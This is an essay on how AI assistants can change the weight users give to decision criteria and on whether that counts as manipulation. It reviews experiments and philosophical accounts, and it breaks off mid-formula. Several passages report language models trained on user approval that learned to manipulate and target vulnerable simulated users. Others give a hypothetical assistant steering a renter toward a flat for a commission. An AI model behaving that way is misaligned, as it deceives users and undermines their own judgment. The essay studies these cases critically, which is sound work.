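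Psychologists have often found decoy effects in the laboratory, possibly because a decoy gives people a reason to choose the target. In an experiment where groups discussed job applicants, the effect was larger when participants were responsible for the chosen candidate. They may have thought harder about how to justify their choice. An assistant that repeatedly asks users to explain their choices might strengthen the effect in the same way.

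Decoys may matter less outside the laboratory. In *No evidence of attraction effect among recommended options*, Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022) tested them in a field experiment covering more than 140,000 searches on a flight-booking website. They added a decoy itinerary that was worse than one of the other recommendations, and found no evidence that this led more customers to choose the better one. An assistant could still tell the user that one option is better than the other, which might have more effect than a list of flights.

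Gaps in the information may be a more practical worry. Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson reported in 2000 that shoppers give more weight to attributes that are described for every option. Shoppers then tend to interpret missing details as supporting their choice. If an assistant finds commute times for both flats but a noise reading for only one, the user may decide mainly by commute, even though the assistant never suggested that commute mattered more.

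### Passing on other people's reasons

Users also ask assistants what other people think of a product or a neighbourhood. Liu and Karahanna tested how reading reviews affects the weight people give to each feature of a product. They asked 52 students to help choose a digital camera for a friend's grandfather, who was in his sixties, had failing eyesight and was not very good with technology. Experienced photographers had picked four features that matter to a beginner like him, such as autofocus and image stabilisation, and four that matter only to advanced photographers, such as a manual mode.

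Each student read ten reviews of one camera. Half of the features came up in all ten reviews and half in only two, and the researchers varied which features were in each half. Afterwards the students listed the features they thought important for the grandfather and divided 100 points among them. A feature that came up in all ten reviews got about 17 points more than one that came up in two. Whether the feature suited a beginner made a difference of about one point, which was not statistically significant.

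The students could have told the suitable features from the unsuitable ones. A separate group of 50 students read one short paragraph about each feature and gave each suitable feature an average of 18.6 points more than each unsuitable one.

The researchers also varied how much the reviewers disagreed and whether the camera's overall rating was 4.5 or 2.5 stars. Disagreement about a feature raised its weight by about 2 points. Students gave more weight to features that matched their early impression of the camera. For instance, someone who already likes a camera may decide that its short battery life doesn't matter much.

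In a second experiment with 99 students, some could earn up to $15 for evaluating the camera accurately. For them, whether a feature suited a beginner did make a significant difference, but only of 2.6 points, compared with 17.6 for how often the feature came up. The payment depended on how accurately they judged the camera's performance on each feature, so it gave them no direct reason to think harder about how much weight to give each one.

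Liu and Karahanna suggest that frequent mentions of a feature make it easier to remember and lead readers to infer that many people care about it. The inference was fairly reasonable here, because all the reviewers presented themselves as inexperienced photographers. The grandfather was inexperienced too, so what they kept mentioning was some evidence of what he would care about.

An assistant that summarises reviews could preserve this imbalance, or remove it by giving each feature equal space. An assistant will also readily say which features are important if a user asks, whereas fewer than 2% of the reviews for one popular camera did so.

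### Using speech instead of text

The same words can have a different effect when people hear them rather than read them. *Splurging with Alexa* (Park, Han and Sela, 2026) studied voicebots, which are devices people talk to, such as Amazon's Alexa. In one experiment, 218 students imagined ordering an iPad, with delivery in 14 days for $2.75 or in 2 days for $11.75. Some heard the options from a voicebot, some typed to a chatbot with the same script, and some used a web page.

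| | Chose faster delivery |
|---|---|
| Voicebot | 51.9% |
| Text chatbot | 23.8% |
| Web page | 23.2% |

The pattern also appeared, less clearly, when students spent real money. They were given a small sum to buy coffee and offered an upgrade to a coffee and snack. When a voicebot made the offer, 74% upgraded, compared with 60% on a web page, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also examined records from 15,585 households that had begun using a voicebot to rent films. In the six months after the switch, households paid an average of 22% more per rental than in the six months before, although they rented slightly fewer films.

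Their explanation is that listening takes effort, because the bot's words are gone once spoken. People can tell without much thought that a better seat or faster delivery is attractive, but they have to compare prices to judge them. When students ordered chocolates, those who used the voicebot later recognised fewer prices than those who used the web page (an average of 1.35 against 2.47), but the two groups recognised the flavours equally well.

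This may not be a criterion shift. In another experiment, students who used a voicebot also rated the price difference between two delivery options as smaller than students who used a web page did (47 out of 100 against 59). Someone who underestimates a price difference has misjudged how the options compare on price, but may care about money as much as ever. The remedy in that case is to show the prices on a screen.

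The voicebots followed fixed scripts, and the effect was weaker when people spoke with a human. Park and colleagues think human conversation is less tiring, partly because people experience voicebots as rigid and likely to misunderstand what they say. A voice assistant built on a modern language model is much less rigid, so it may affect spending less than these bots did, though users would still have to remember the prices.

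### What conversation adds

The experiments described so far show what can change how people weigh criteria. None of them used a language model, but it is reasonable to expect similar effects in chat. A conversational format is not enough by itself, since the typed chatbot in the iPad experiment had no more effect than a web page. The effect probably depends on what the assistant says and asks, and a language model can adapt both to each user's previous answer.

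#### Clarifying questions

Many assistants now ask a question or two before answering to learn what the user wants. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how these questions affect what users do next. Their 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and a matter of preference. One part of the smart lock decision was installation, which had to happen within a week, but participants could choose whether to do it themselves.

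The assistant first asked half of the participants about their preferences on two of the three parts, then gave an answer that followed those preferences. It answered the other half immediately. Two of the three answers each person received broke one of the requirements, for example by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The researchers assembled the answers from paragraphs language models had written in advance, to keep them comparable.

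| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted an answer that broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |
| Felt they had many criteria to keep track of (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.9 |

Participants who answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also made fewer requests for changes based on their own preferences, which suggests that the questions had already captured those preferences. But they were more willing to accept mistakes, especially in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of the assistant's answers when the mistake was in one of those parts, and 43% when it was in the part the assistant had not asked about.

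This result can be reconciled with the tent experiment, where asking about an attribute made it count for more. A question about installing the lock yourself may draw attention to that preference and away from the deadline, which belongs to the same part of the decision. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may regard a topic as settled once they have discussed it. Alternatively, a paragraph that follows their stated preference may look right to them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because users' answers also shaped the text.

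The researchers also didn't measure how much each requirement mattered to participants. The requirements came from the scenario, and a participant who overlooked a deadline may have cared about it as much as before. Still, a user who stops checking a requirement will choose as if they had dropped it. For example, someone who tells an assistant which kind of quiet street they like might then not notice that a flat is over their budget.

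#### The order and length of considerations

People tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. *Persuasive Recommendation* points out that this could matter at several stages of using an older recommender system, such as when it orders its questions, the attributes on a comparison page or the products. A chat assistant makes the same choices, and it usually lists considerations without explaining their order.

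The camera experiment is the best evidence on the effect of length. It suggests that a criterion gains weight when it gets more space, even if nobody claims it is important. But ten mentions of noise in a chat come from one assistant rather than ten reviewers, so a user who notices this has less reason to infer that many people care about noise. The repeated mentions may still make noise easier to remember.

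The timing of the assistant's verdict may also matter. If the assistant opens by saying that flat B looks better, the user may then give less weight to the criteria on which B does badly, as the students did with the camera. An assistant that discusses the criteria first and gives its verdict last might avoid some of this. These predictions about chat are inferences from the older experiments.

#### Summaries of the user's priorities

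Assistants often sum up what a user has told them, as in "so quiet matters most to you, and you can live with a longer commute". A summary like this can correct a misunderstanding, but it can also turn a passing remark about neighbours into the user's top priority. The user may accept it because it sounds like something they said.

The closest older research concerns personalised product offers. Kramer (2007), in *The Effect of Measurement Task Transparency on Preference Construction*, argued that because people's preferences are often ill-defined, their response to such an offer may depend on how easily they can identify the preferences they stated earlier. Similarly, users may find a recommendation more persuasive if it follows a summary in which they recognise their own words. That would make a slanted summary harder to resist, but this is also an inference, because Kramer studied product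 offers.

Experiments with live language models have mostly measured the effect of a whole conversation. Rahman and colleagues told their assistants to support participants' reasoning without recommending anything, and still found a temporary shift in value priorities towards personal concerns. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), however, advice from an AI chatbot did not change people's decisions about real money. Neither result shows which part of a conversation changes the weight users give to criteria, or how much a question contributes compared with a summary.

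### A model of assistance as a change in weights

Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, expressed the idea that AI assistance changes people's weights as a formula. They fitted it to data from an experiment in which people predicted whether patients had diabetes, with help from an AI system. In the model, a person without help predicts diabetes if the weighted sum of the case's features, $\sum_i w_i x_i$, is above zero. When the AI gives its own prediction first, the total becomes

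$$\sum_i (w_i + r \, c \, \delta_i) \, x_i$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the AI predicts diabetes and −1 if it doesn't, $c$ is the AI's stated confidence, and $\delta_i$ is how far a fully confident prediction would move the weight on feature $i$. For someone who trusts the AI, the $\delta_i$ are positive. Suppose a case has two features with values of 0.8 and 0.3, and the person's weights are −1 and 1. The weighted total is −0.5, so they predict no diabetes. If the AI then predicts diabetes with confidence 0.9, and both $\delta_i$ are 1, the total rises to 0.49 and the person changes their answer.

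This model predicted people's decisions better than the alternatives the researchers tried, but that doesn't establish that people reweighed the features. In the model, every $\delta_i$ must have the same sign and no feature can be negative, so a prediction from a trusted AI always pushes the total towards the AI's answer. A person who deferred to the AI without reconsidering any feature would produce much the same data.

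The case for reweighting is stronger when the AI only highlighted the features it considered important and did not show its prediction. Li and colleagues found that highlighting alone seemed to redirect the attention of people who decide intuitively more than that of people who reflect. But even then, a weight in this task is a factual belief about what predicts diabetes, not a preference like a renter's for quiet.

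### Changes over repeated use

The model treats each decision separately, so it leaves out any influence that builds up over time. Researchers had already studied this kind of influence in the recommender systems that select videos, music and news. Suppose a video service trains its recommender to maximise how much people watch over a year. The recommender could succeed by finding videos that suit each person's tastes, or by showing videos that gradually change those tastes so they are easier to satisfy.

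In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues argued that before releasing a recommender, designers should estimate how it would change its users' preferences. Their method used records of past behaviour to learn how preferences change. It then penalised recommenders for moving users outside a range of "safe shifts", such as the changes that would have happened without the system. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulation and still kept users engaged.

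The work showed that the incentive exists and that designers could try to limit it. But its users were simulated, so it did not show how much real services change people's tastes. Even with real users, a change in taste would be hard to identify, because someone who starts watching more cooking videos may just have discovered that the service has good ones.

Later research extended the concern to language models. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when it can change what people want. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate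 those users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved normally with everyone else.

A chat assistant with memory could also reinforce a user's criteria without any such incentive. For example, it might record "cares most about quiet" after the conversation about flats. When the same user asks for help choosing an office a year later, the assistant starts with the quiet ones. The user may take this as a sign that quiet is important to them, although the record comes from one evening when they were annoyed with their neighbours.

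## Judging whether the influence is manipulation

An assistant can change how a user weighs criteria without manipulating the user. Judging whether it has manipulated them requires a definition of manipulation, and definitions in AI research often combine several features. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation as influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make judgments, and adds that it often works covertly and bypasses deliberation. But someone can exploit a weakness openly, or influence a person covertly without exploiting any weakness. Philosophers have based separate accounts of manipulation on these features, so the same conversation can count as manipulation under one account but not another.

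Three conversations about the two flats illustrate the differences. In each, everything the assistant says about noise is true, and the user starts to give quiet more weight and the commute less, then rents flat B.

In the sleep conversation, the assistant raises noise because the user mentions sleeping badly. In the sales conversation, the user sleeps soundly, but the assistant dwells on noise to make them choose B, because the company that runs the assistant earns a commission on B. In the habit conversation, the user also sleeps soundly. The assistant dwells on noise because it does so with everyone who asks about flats, and it has no aim concerning A or B.

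| Is it manipulation? | Sleep | Sales | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trickery | No | Yes | No, because there is no attempt to trick |
| Pressure | No | No, unless the assistant nags | No |
| Bypassing deliberation | No | Probably | Unclear |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if the aim or effect is hard to notice | Possibly |
| Carelessness about reasons | No | Yes | Depends on the version |

### Trickery

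In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. He explains these ideals in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if a person focuses too much on something less relevant to the choice, so it is possible to trick someone using only true statements.

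Noggle applied this idea to nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing options. According to *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018), making a fact more salient is manipulative if the fact then stands out more than its relevance and importance to the decision justify. Highlighting a fact that is true and important is not manipulative.

Noise is important to someone who sleeps badly, so the sleep conversation isn't manipulation. The sales conversation is manipulation because the assistant tries to make a sound sleeper give noise more attention than it deserves. In the habit conversation, the user's attention ends up just as distorted, but the assistant didn't try to distort it, so by the 1996 definition the user has made a mistake but hasn't been manipulated.

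In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk objects that some manipulators leave their victims in a reasonable state of mind. In one of Klenk's examples, a politician who doesn't care about the environment finds out that voters do, and wins them over with good arguments for protecting it. The sales conversation becomes a similar case if the user does sleep badly. The assistant still talks about noise only to earn the commission, but the user now gives noise the attention it deserves. A defender of the trickery account could say that people ought not to act on insincere influence. Klenk answers that this comes close to defining manipulation as getting someone to break a rule against being manipulated.

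The defender may do better to accept that this user was not manipulated, because a disinterested adviser would have given them the same emphasis. The user can still complain that the company concealed its commission and would have treated a sound sleeper the same way.

### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King placed manipulation between persuasion and coercion in their 1986 history of informed consent. In their example, a patient takes a drug because the physician has made it clear that they would be upset if the patient refused. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best course, but could still refuse it.

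*Manipulation, salience, and nudges* concludes that changing what is salient does not look manipulative on this account. The assistant does not pressure the user against choosing A in any of the three conversations. It would if it brought up noise again every time the user tried to settle on A, because nagging is a form of pressure.

Defining manipulation as pressure misses manipulators who use none, such as Iago, who tricks Othello into jealousy. But most philosophers who discuss pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition fits more cases because it covers both deception and playing on a person's supposed weakness, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common.

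Noggle argues in a 2025 book that trickery and pressure both manipulate people by inducing mistakes. A person who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting against their own better judgment. For example, a user might still think option A is better but book option B to end the assistant's nagging. That user's criteria haven't changed, so a researcher who looked only for a shift in criteria would miss the manipulation.

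### Bypassing deliberation

Many people think of manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to say how fully an influence must do this to count. Hardly any everyday tactic qualifies if it must bypass deliberation completely, as in exaggerated stories about subliminal advertising, but if any non-rational influence is enough, even dressing up for a job interview is manipulation.

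Sunstein (2015) takes a middle position in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*. He counts an attempt to influence someone's choice as manipulation if it doesn't "sufficiently" engage their ability to think the matter over, and as more manipulative the less it engages that ability. In the sleep conversation, the assistant gives the user something relevant to reflect on. The sales conversation resembles a tactic Sunstein mentions in a footnote, where a seller makes a real feature of a product appear far more important than it is. In *Manipulation* (2025), he adds the example of an estate company that encourages prospective tenants to look only at the monthly price, although electricity, water, repairs and upkeep will cost them a great deal.

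The conversation in which the assistant talks about noise out of habit is harder to classify. If manipulation requires trying to influence a choice, the assistant may not be manipulating the user. But Sunstein's article also describes statements as manipulative when they don't engage people's deliberation enough, and that could include statements made out of habit.

Sunstein acknowledges that the word "sufficiently" is vague. The defence is that manipulation comes in degrees and some cases are borderline, such as a website redesigned to attract customers to the most expensive products. Sunstein suggests that a justified sense of betrayal afterwards often marks manipulation. A user who found out about the commission might well feel betrayed, whereas one who found out about the habit would probably just be annoyed.

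A manipulator can also use a person's good reasoning. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, imagines a grocer who arranges a shop so that customers come to the high-profit, lower-quality snacks first. Customers often take the first snack that is good enough, which is a sensible rule when a full comparison would take too long. They are also free to walk on if they see a reason to. Parmer concludes that the customers may be reasoning well, and that the grocer manipulates them by relying on that reasoning.

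An assistant could do the same to a user who chooses by the most important criterion on which the flats differ. If commute comes first, the user chooses A. If the assistant gets the user to put quiet first, the user applies the same rule correctly and chooses B. Parmer adds that the grocer's method works better when customers' motives are their own, because customers then have no wish to interrupt those motives. So even a user's sincere approval of the choice doesn't rule out manipulation.

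Sunstein's account can cover this case if we ask what the user deliberated about. They thought carefully about which flat was quieter, but perhaps not about whether quiet should matter most.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The political theorist Alan Ware proposed a similar view in 1981. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) reports that Ware's list of what a manipulator may change includes a person's reasons for choosing and "the weight that those reasons carry". A criterion shift fits Ware's description if the user doesn't know or understand how the assistant affected their choice.

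Whether the influence is hidden depends on which facts the user needs to know. *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (De Marco and Douglas, 2023) distinguishes facts about the setting in which someone chooses, how that setting affects choices, and who arranged it and why. In the sales conversation, the user can scroll up and see how many paragraphs are about noise. They would find it much harder to see that those paragraphs changed how they weigh the criteria, or that the company earns a commission.

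In the habit conversation, the assistant has no aim to conceal, but the user may still not notice the effect. In the sleep conversation, the assistant doesn't need to hide anything, since it can say that it brought up noise because the user sleeps badly.

In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation is often quite open, and borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father tells his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. He knows this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. Even if she sees exactly what he is doing, it still seems manipulative.

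Klenk also objects that if influence has to stay hidden to be manipulation, the assistant in the sales conversation manipulates a user who misses the tactic but not one who notices it, even though it says the same thing to both. That would make users partly responsible for preventing manipulation. Klenk worries that governments would then find it easier to educate the public than to regulate manipulators.

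The hidden-influence view could count an attempt to hide the influence as enough for manipulation, even if an alert user notices it. Susser and colleagues reject this change, and it still wouldn't cover an open guilt trip. The view does give a simple way to tell manipulation from persuasion and coercion, both of which are usually open.

### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method reveals that person's reasons for it. The father fits this definition because he chose guilt for its effect on his daughter and didn't care whether it helped her see a good reason to stay at home.

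On this account, the sales conversation is manipulation even if the user happens to sleep badly, because the assistant would have dwelt on noise either way. In the sleep conversation, the assistant brought up noise because it gave this user a reason to prefer B.

Klenk's two papers classify the habit conversation differently. The 2021 definition requires an aim, so an assistant without one doesn't manipulate, however careless it is. *Interpersonal Manipulation* instead bases the judgment on whether the influencer would have chosen another method if this one had not revealed the person's reasons. The assistant would have talked about noise regardless, so by that test it manipulates.

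Defining manipulation as careless influence may be too broad, since it would cover a lot of selling and parenting. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. The reply is consistent, but it makes calling something manipulation less useful, because someone who shows that an assistant was careless in Klenk's sense would still need to show that the user has grounds for complaint.

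However, Klenk doesn't require influencers to be disinterested. A marketer who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a medicine doesn't have to care about the goals of everyone who reads it. A company could also earn a commission on B without manipulating anyone, as long as its assistant mentioned noise only to users who had a reason to care about it.

We may not need to choose between these accounts to judge a particular case. Barnhill has argued that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. When an assistant has shifted a user's criteria, that feature is often disproportionate emphasis.

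### What the emphasis should be proportionate to

Even when everyone agrees on the weights, it isn't obvious how much attention each criterion deserves. The user began with weights of 0.5 for commute, 0.3 for quiet and 0.2 for rent. The flats cost the same, so rent can't help the user choose, yet dividing attention by weight would give rent a fifth of the conversation.

Suppose instead that the attention each criterion gets should be proportional to its weight multiplied by the difference between the flats' scores on it. The flats differ by five points on both commute and quiet, so commute should get 62.5% of the attention, quiet 37.5% and rent none. Yet a user who already knows both commutes may learn more from a conversation that is mostly about noise. Counting words can therefore reveal only large imbalances.

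The harder question is whose view of the weights should count. Parmer gives the example of a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation to remove a cancerous growth from his throat. The operation may fail, and either way he will need a feeding tube for a long time and face a painful recovery. She suspects that he will give these drawbacks too much weight and refuse. So she considers telling him that four out of five comparable patients are free of cancer for at least five years, instead of saying that one in five still has it. With either wording, she would tell him about the tube and the other difficulties.

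#### The influencer's own view

Noggle's 1996 account judges influence by the influencer's own view of what is important. Someone who sincerely tries to move another person toward that view isn't a manipulator, just as someone who sincerely says something false isn't a liar. By this standard, the surgeon doesn't manipulate her patient, because she is trying to bring the weights he gives his criteria closer to what she believes is right.

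The problem with this standard is that a sufficiently confident adviser could never manipulate anyone through emphasis. An adviser who believed that quiet mattered more than everything else combined could talk only about noise, and that would not be disproportionate under the standard.

It is also unclear whose view to use for an assistant. Noggle raises this problem for political advertisements, which may be the work of dozens of people. An assistant's emphasis may come from its training texts, the people who rated its answers, or a company's instructions. Perhaps none of the people behind these sources had an opinion about how much noise should matter to this user.

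#### The user's settled values

The user's own values seem a better guide. If the patient has long cared more about eating normally than about living longer, the surgeon's framing works against his values. If he most wants to live longer but is frightened of the tube, she may be helping him act on his values.

However, research on preference construction suggests that many people have no settled weights for a choice like this. Others have weights that rest on inexperience. Someone who has never lived on a noisy street may not care much about quiet until they live on one. If every departure from a user's starting weights counted as distortion, an assistant could never help the user reconsider those weights without distorting the decision.

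Noggle quotes a more flexible definition from the political scientist James Fishkin, in which a message manipulates someone if it is intended to change their views in a way they wouldn't accept if they thought about it under good conditions. This allows for reconsideration, but an evaluator then has to work out what the user would accept.

#### Objective importance

Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, judge the influence by how important a consideration really is. This standard doesn't depend on a confident adviser's opinion or on the user's inexperience. But it can count an honest mistake as manipulation, and it would clear a cynical seller who happened to be right about what mattered.

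It can also make evaluators disrespectful. In a review of George Akerlof and Robert Shiller's book *Phishing for Phools*, Sarah Skwire accused the two economists of seeing manipulation wherever poorer people made choices that the economists considered irrational. Similarly, an evaluator who prefers quiet streets might suspect any assistant that stresses short commutes, even though there may be no fact about how much quiet a person should trade for a shorter journey.

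#### Combining the standards

Separating ends from means solves part of this problem. The weight a user puts on quiet depends on how much they care about sleep and how much quiet helps them sleep. Whether noise disturbs this user's sleep is a matter of fact, so an objective standard is appropriate there. The user's own values are a better default for deciding how much sleep should count against time with friends. The influencer's view is more useful for deciding how much to blame the influencer.

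These standards give the same result in the sales conversation. Noise barely affects this user's sleep, the user had given noise little weight, and the company stressed it to make money. But if a user has no settled view about sleep and free time, none of the standards determines the right emphasis.

#### When some framing is unavoidable

Defenders of nudges often point out that the surgeon has to present the figures in some way, so she might as well choose the way that helps. An assistant likewise has to mention some criterion first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a counterexample set on a crowded subway train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, an assistant isn't justified in choosing the emphasis that sells flat B just because it has to emphasize something.

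The surgeon has a better motive than a company seeking a commission, but Klenk would probably still count her as a manipulator if she picked the framing because it works rather than because it helps the patient see his reasons. Klenk says this about well-meaning nudgers in general, but allows that manipulation is often permissible.

### Systems without intentions

The habit conversation is hard to judge because most accounts of manipulation assume that someone has an aim. But people can manipulate with less intention than this suggests. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate just by wanting their way and being reckless about how they get it, even if they are unaware of this. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to.

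Software may influence people without having a motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps those that increase purchases. The algorithm could arrive at a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. Some philosophers would say this isn't manipulation because nobody intended it, while others would call it manipulation in a looser sense. One could also drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or trace the manipulation back to designers who took too little care.

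One test in Ware's definition is whether we would normally hold a moral agent in the influencer's position responsible for the results. We can apply this test to an assistant without deciding whether the assistant is itself a moral agent.

Klenk suggested in 2021 that machines might be unable to avoid manipulation, because most of them couldn't understand causes, let alone reasons. That premise now looks dated, since a current assistant can easily explain why noise matters to someone who sleeps badly. The assistant might still emphasize noise for some other reason, which an evaluator can test by having a user mention that they sleep soundly. If the assistant says just as much about noise to that user, the user's reasons are probably not guiding its emphasis.

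It also matters how the assistant acquired the habit. Its training texts about renting may have contained many complaints about neighbours. Or the company may have trained it to increase bookings, and talking about noise led more users to book expensive flats on quiet streets. The conversations could be identical, but in the second case the assistant emphasises noise because doing so increased bookings. That case resembles the experiments by Marcus Williams and colleagues described earlier, in which language models learned to manipulate simulated users because training rewarded them for the users' approval.

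It seems reasonable to call the habit manipulative if it came from rewarding the assistant for bookings, and to blame the company for not checking how the assistant was getting them. If the habit came from the training texts, "bias" is probably a better word. The company should correct the habit either way, because the user ends up with the same distorted weights.

### Transparency and ease of resistance

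De Marco and Douglas examine an argument that a nudge must be transparent to be permissible. Its premises are that a nudge is permissible only if people can easily resist it, that they can easily resist it only if they can easily become aware of it, and that they can easily become aware of it only if it is transparent.

De Marco and Douglas reject the claim that people must be aware of an influence to resist it. For example, a user who has firmly decided to live within 20 minutes of work may turn down flat B without noticing how much the assistant said about noise.

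A person can know about an influence and still fail to resist it. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who isn't planning to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts about not having children.

"Transparent" can also mean different things. De Marco and Douglas distinguish being willing or able to defend a nudge in public from disclosing it, and being able to notice a nudge from actually noticing it. A company could be willing to defend its assistant's emphasis without users hearing about it. A notice about the commission on B would reveal the company's interest, but not that several paragraphs about noise may change how much the user cares about quiet. Experiments can test whether such notices help users.

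An influence can also be manipulative when it is easy to resist. Parmer's customers could easily walk past the first shelf, but the grocer still manipulates them. Similarly, a user's ability to close the chat window doesn't change whether the assistant in the sales conversation was manipulating them. Disclosure and ease of resistance still matter morally, because disclosure can help others hold a company to account, and people have more control over an influence they can easily resist.

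### Manipulation that helps

An assistant can manipulate someone and help them at the same time. The user in the sales conversation, for example, may be very happy in flat B. Most philosophers treat manipulation as presumptively wrong but think other considerations can outweigh this. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The friend's action may be justified on balance, though an honest way to help would have been better. An assistant would rarely have this excuse, because it can usually remind her of the reasons she gave for leaving.

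## Judging whether the new criteria are the user's own

Suppose the user sleeps badly and, after an honest conversation about noise, now gives quiet a weight of 0.5 and the commute 0.3. Flat B is better by these weights, but flat A is better by their earlier ones. Whether the conversation helped them seems to depend on which set of weights we use to judge it, and there are problems with both.

### Judging by the new criteria

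A user who is asked afterwards whether a change was good will answer using their new criteria, so the change itself may have caused their approval. If satisfaction follows the weighted sum, the user would originally have rated flat A at 6.6. An assistant could raise that rating to 9, without any change to the flat, by persuading them that only the commute matters.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Even the most common kind of severe sign appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe signs got more approval than average. Separately, some users who sent messages Claude had drafted came to regret it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Some people may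 want to hand a judgment over, so the ratings don't show that users in the conversations with these signs were worse off, but they do suggest that a user's approval is a poor way to rule out harm.

In his philosophical study *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster explained why even sincere satisfaction can be poor evidence. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. By his own standards, he then loses nothing by going without them, but he only holds those standards because he can't have the grapes. Elster calls such preferences adaptive because they change, without the person noticing, to fit what is available. If preferences adapted completely, people would be satisfied with whatever anyone did, so their satisfaction would give no reason to choose one action over another.

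The fox in Aesop's fable changes his belief about whether the grapes are sweet. He would have changed a criterion if he had decided that sweetness didn't matter. An assistant could cause that kind of change by controlling which options a user sees. If it lists only flats far from the centre, the user may come to feel that a short commute was never very important.

Yet people also adjust to their circumstances sensibly. Elster approves of character planning, in which someone deliberately learns to want what they can have. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that Elster never clearly distinguishes character planning from the formation of adaptive preferences. Colburn proposes that an adaptive preference has an explanation of which the person is necessarily unaware. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he knew he thought so only because they were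 out of reach. Unconscious formation alone doesn't make a preference adaptive, since most preferences, including a desire for food, form unconsciously.

*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that people can tell the good ones from the bad by their own appraisal. That seems right for a renter who can't afford the city centre and learns to enjoy the suburbs. Self-appraisal is less helpful when the user has been talking to an assistant, because the conversation may have changed the criteria they use to appraise their preferences.

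### Judging by the old criteria

An assistant that held to the criteria the user started with would avoid this problem, but it would also leave no room for the user to learn better ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences. If Charlie starts out approving of unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Another character, Derek, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

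The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences are transformative. People learn something from them that they couldn't have known beforehand, and what they value may change. Becoming a parent is the usual example. Someone who now gives family life little weight can't tell what being a parent would be like for them or how much they would come to care about it, so their present criteria are a poor basis for the decision.

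One objection is that people can ask parents. Their answers are some evidence, but parents have been through the same change and judge it by the values it gave them. Agnes Callard's work on aspiration offers a better reply. People often approach a new value gradually, acting on a partial sense that something is worth caring about and understanding it better as they go. On this view, the change can be rational even though the person couldn't fully justify it at the start. For example, a user who isn't sure how much quiet matters can spend a few nights on each street.

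*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies Paul's argument to assistants, warning that anchoring users to their present values may keep them from experiences that would help them grow. It proposes that the assistant quickly update its model of the user's values. This reduces the risk of holding users to values they no longer have, but it also means the assistant could soon base its advice on a criterion it introduced itself.

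In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Richard Pettigrew treats a decision such as whether to become a parent as one that a person makes on behalf of their past, present and future selves. Future selves count because the decision affects them, and past selves may count because they made sacrifices that put the person where they are now. As a compromise, he proposes choosing by a weighted average of what these selves value.

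In the flat example, A leads by 1.0 on the old weights and trails by 1.0 on the new ones. If the earlier self gets a share $\alpha$ of the say and the later self gets the rest, A's overall advantage is

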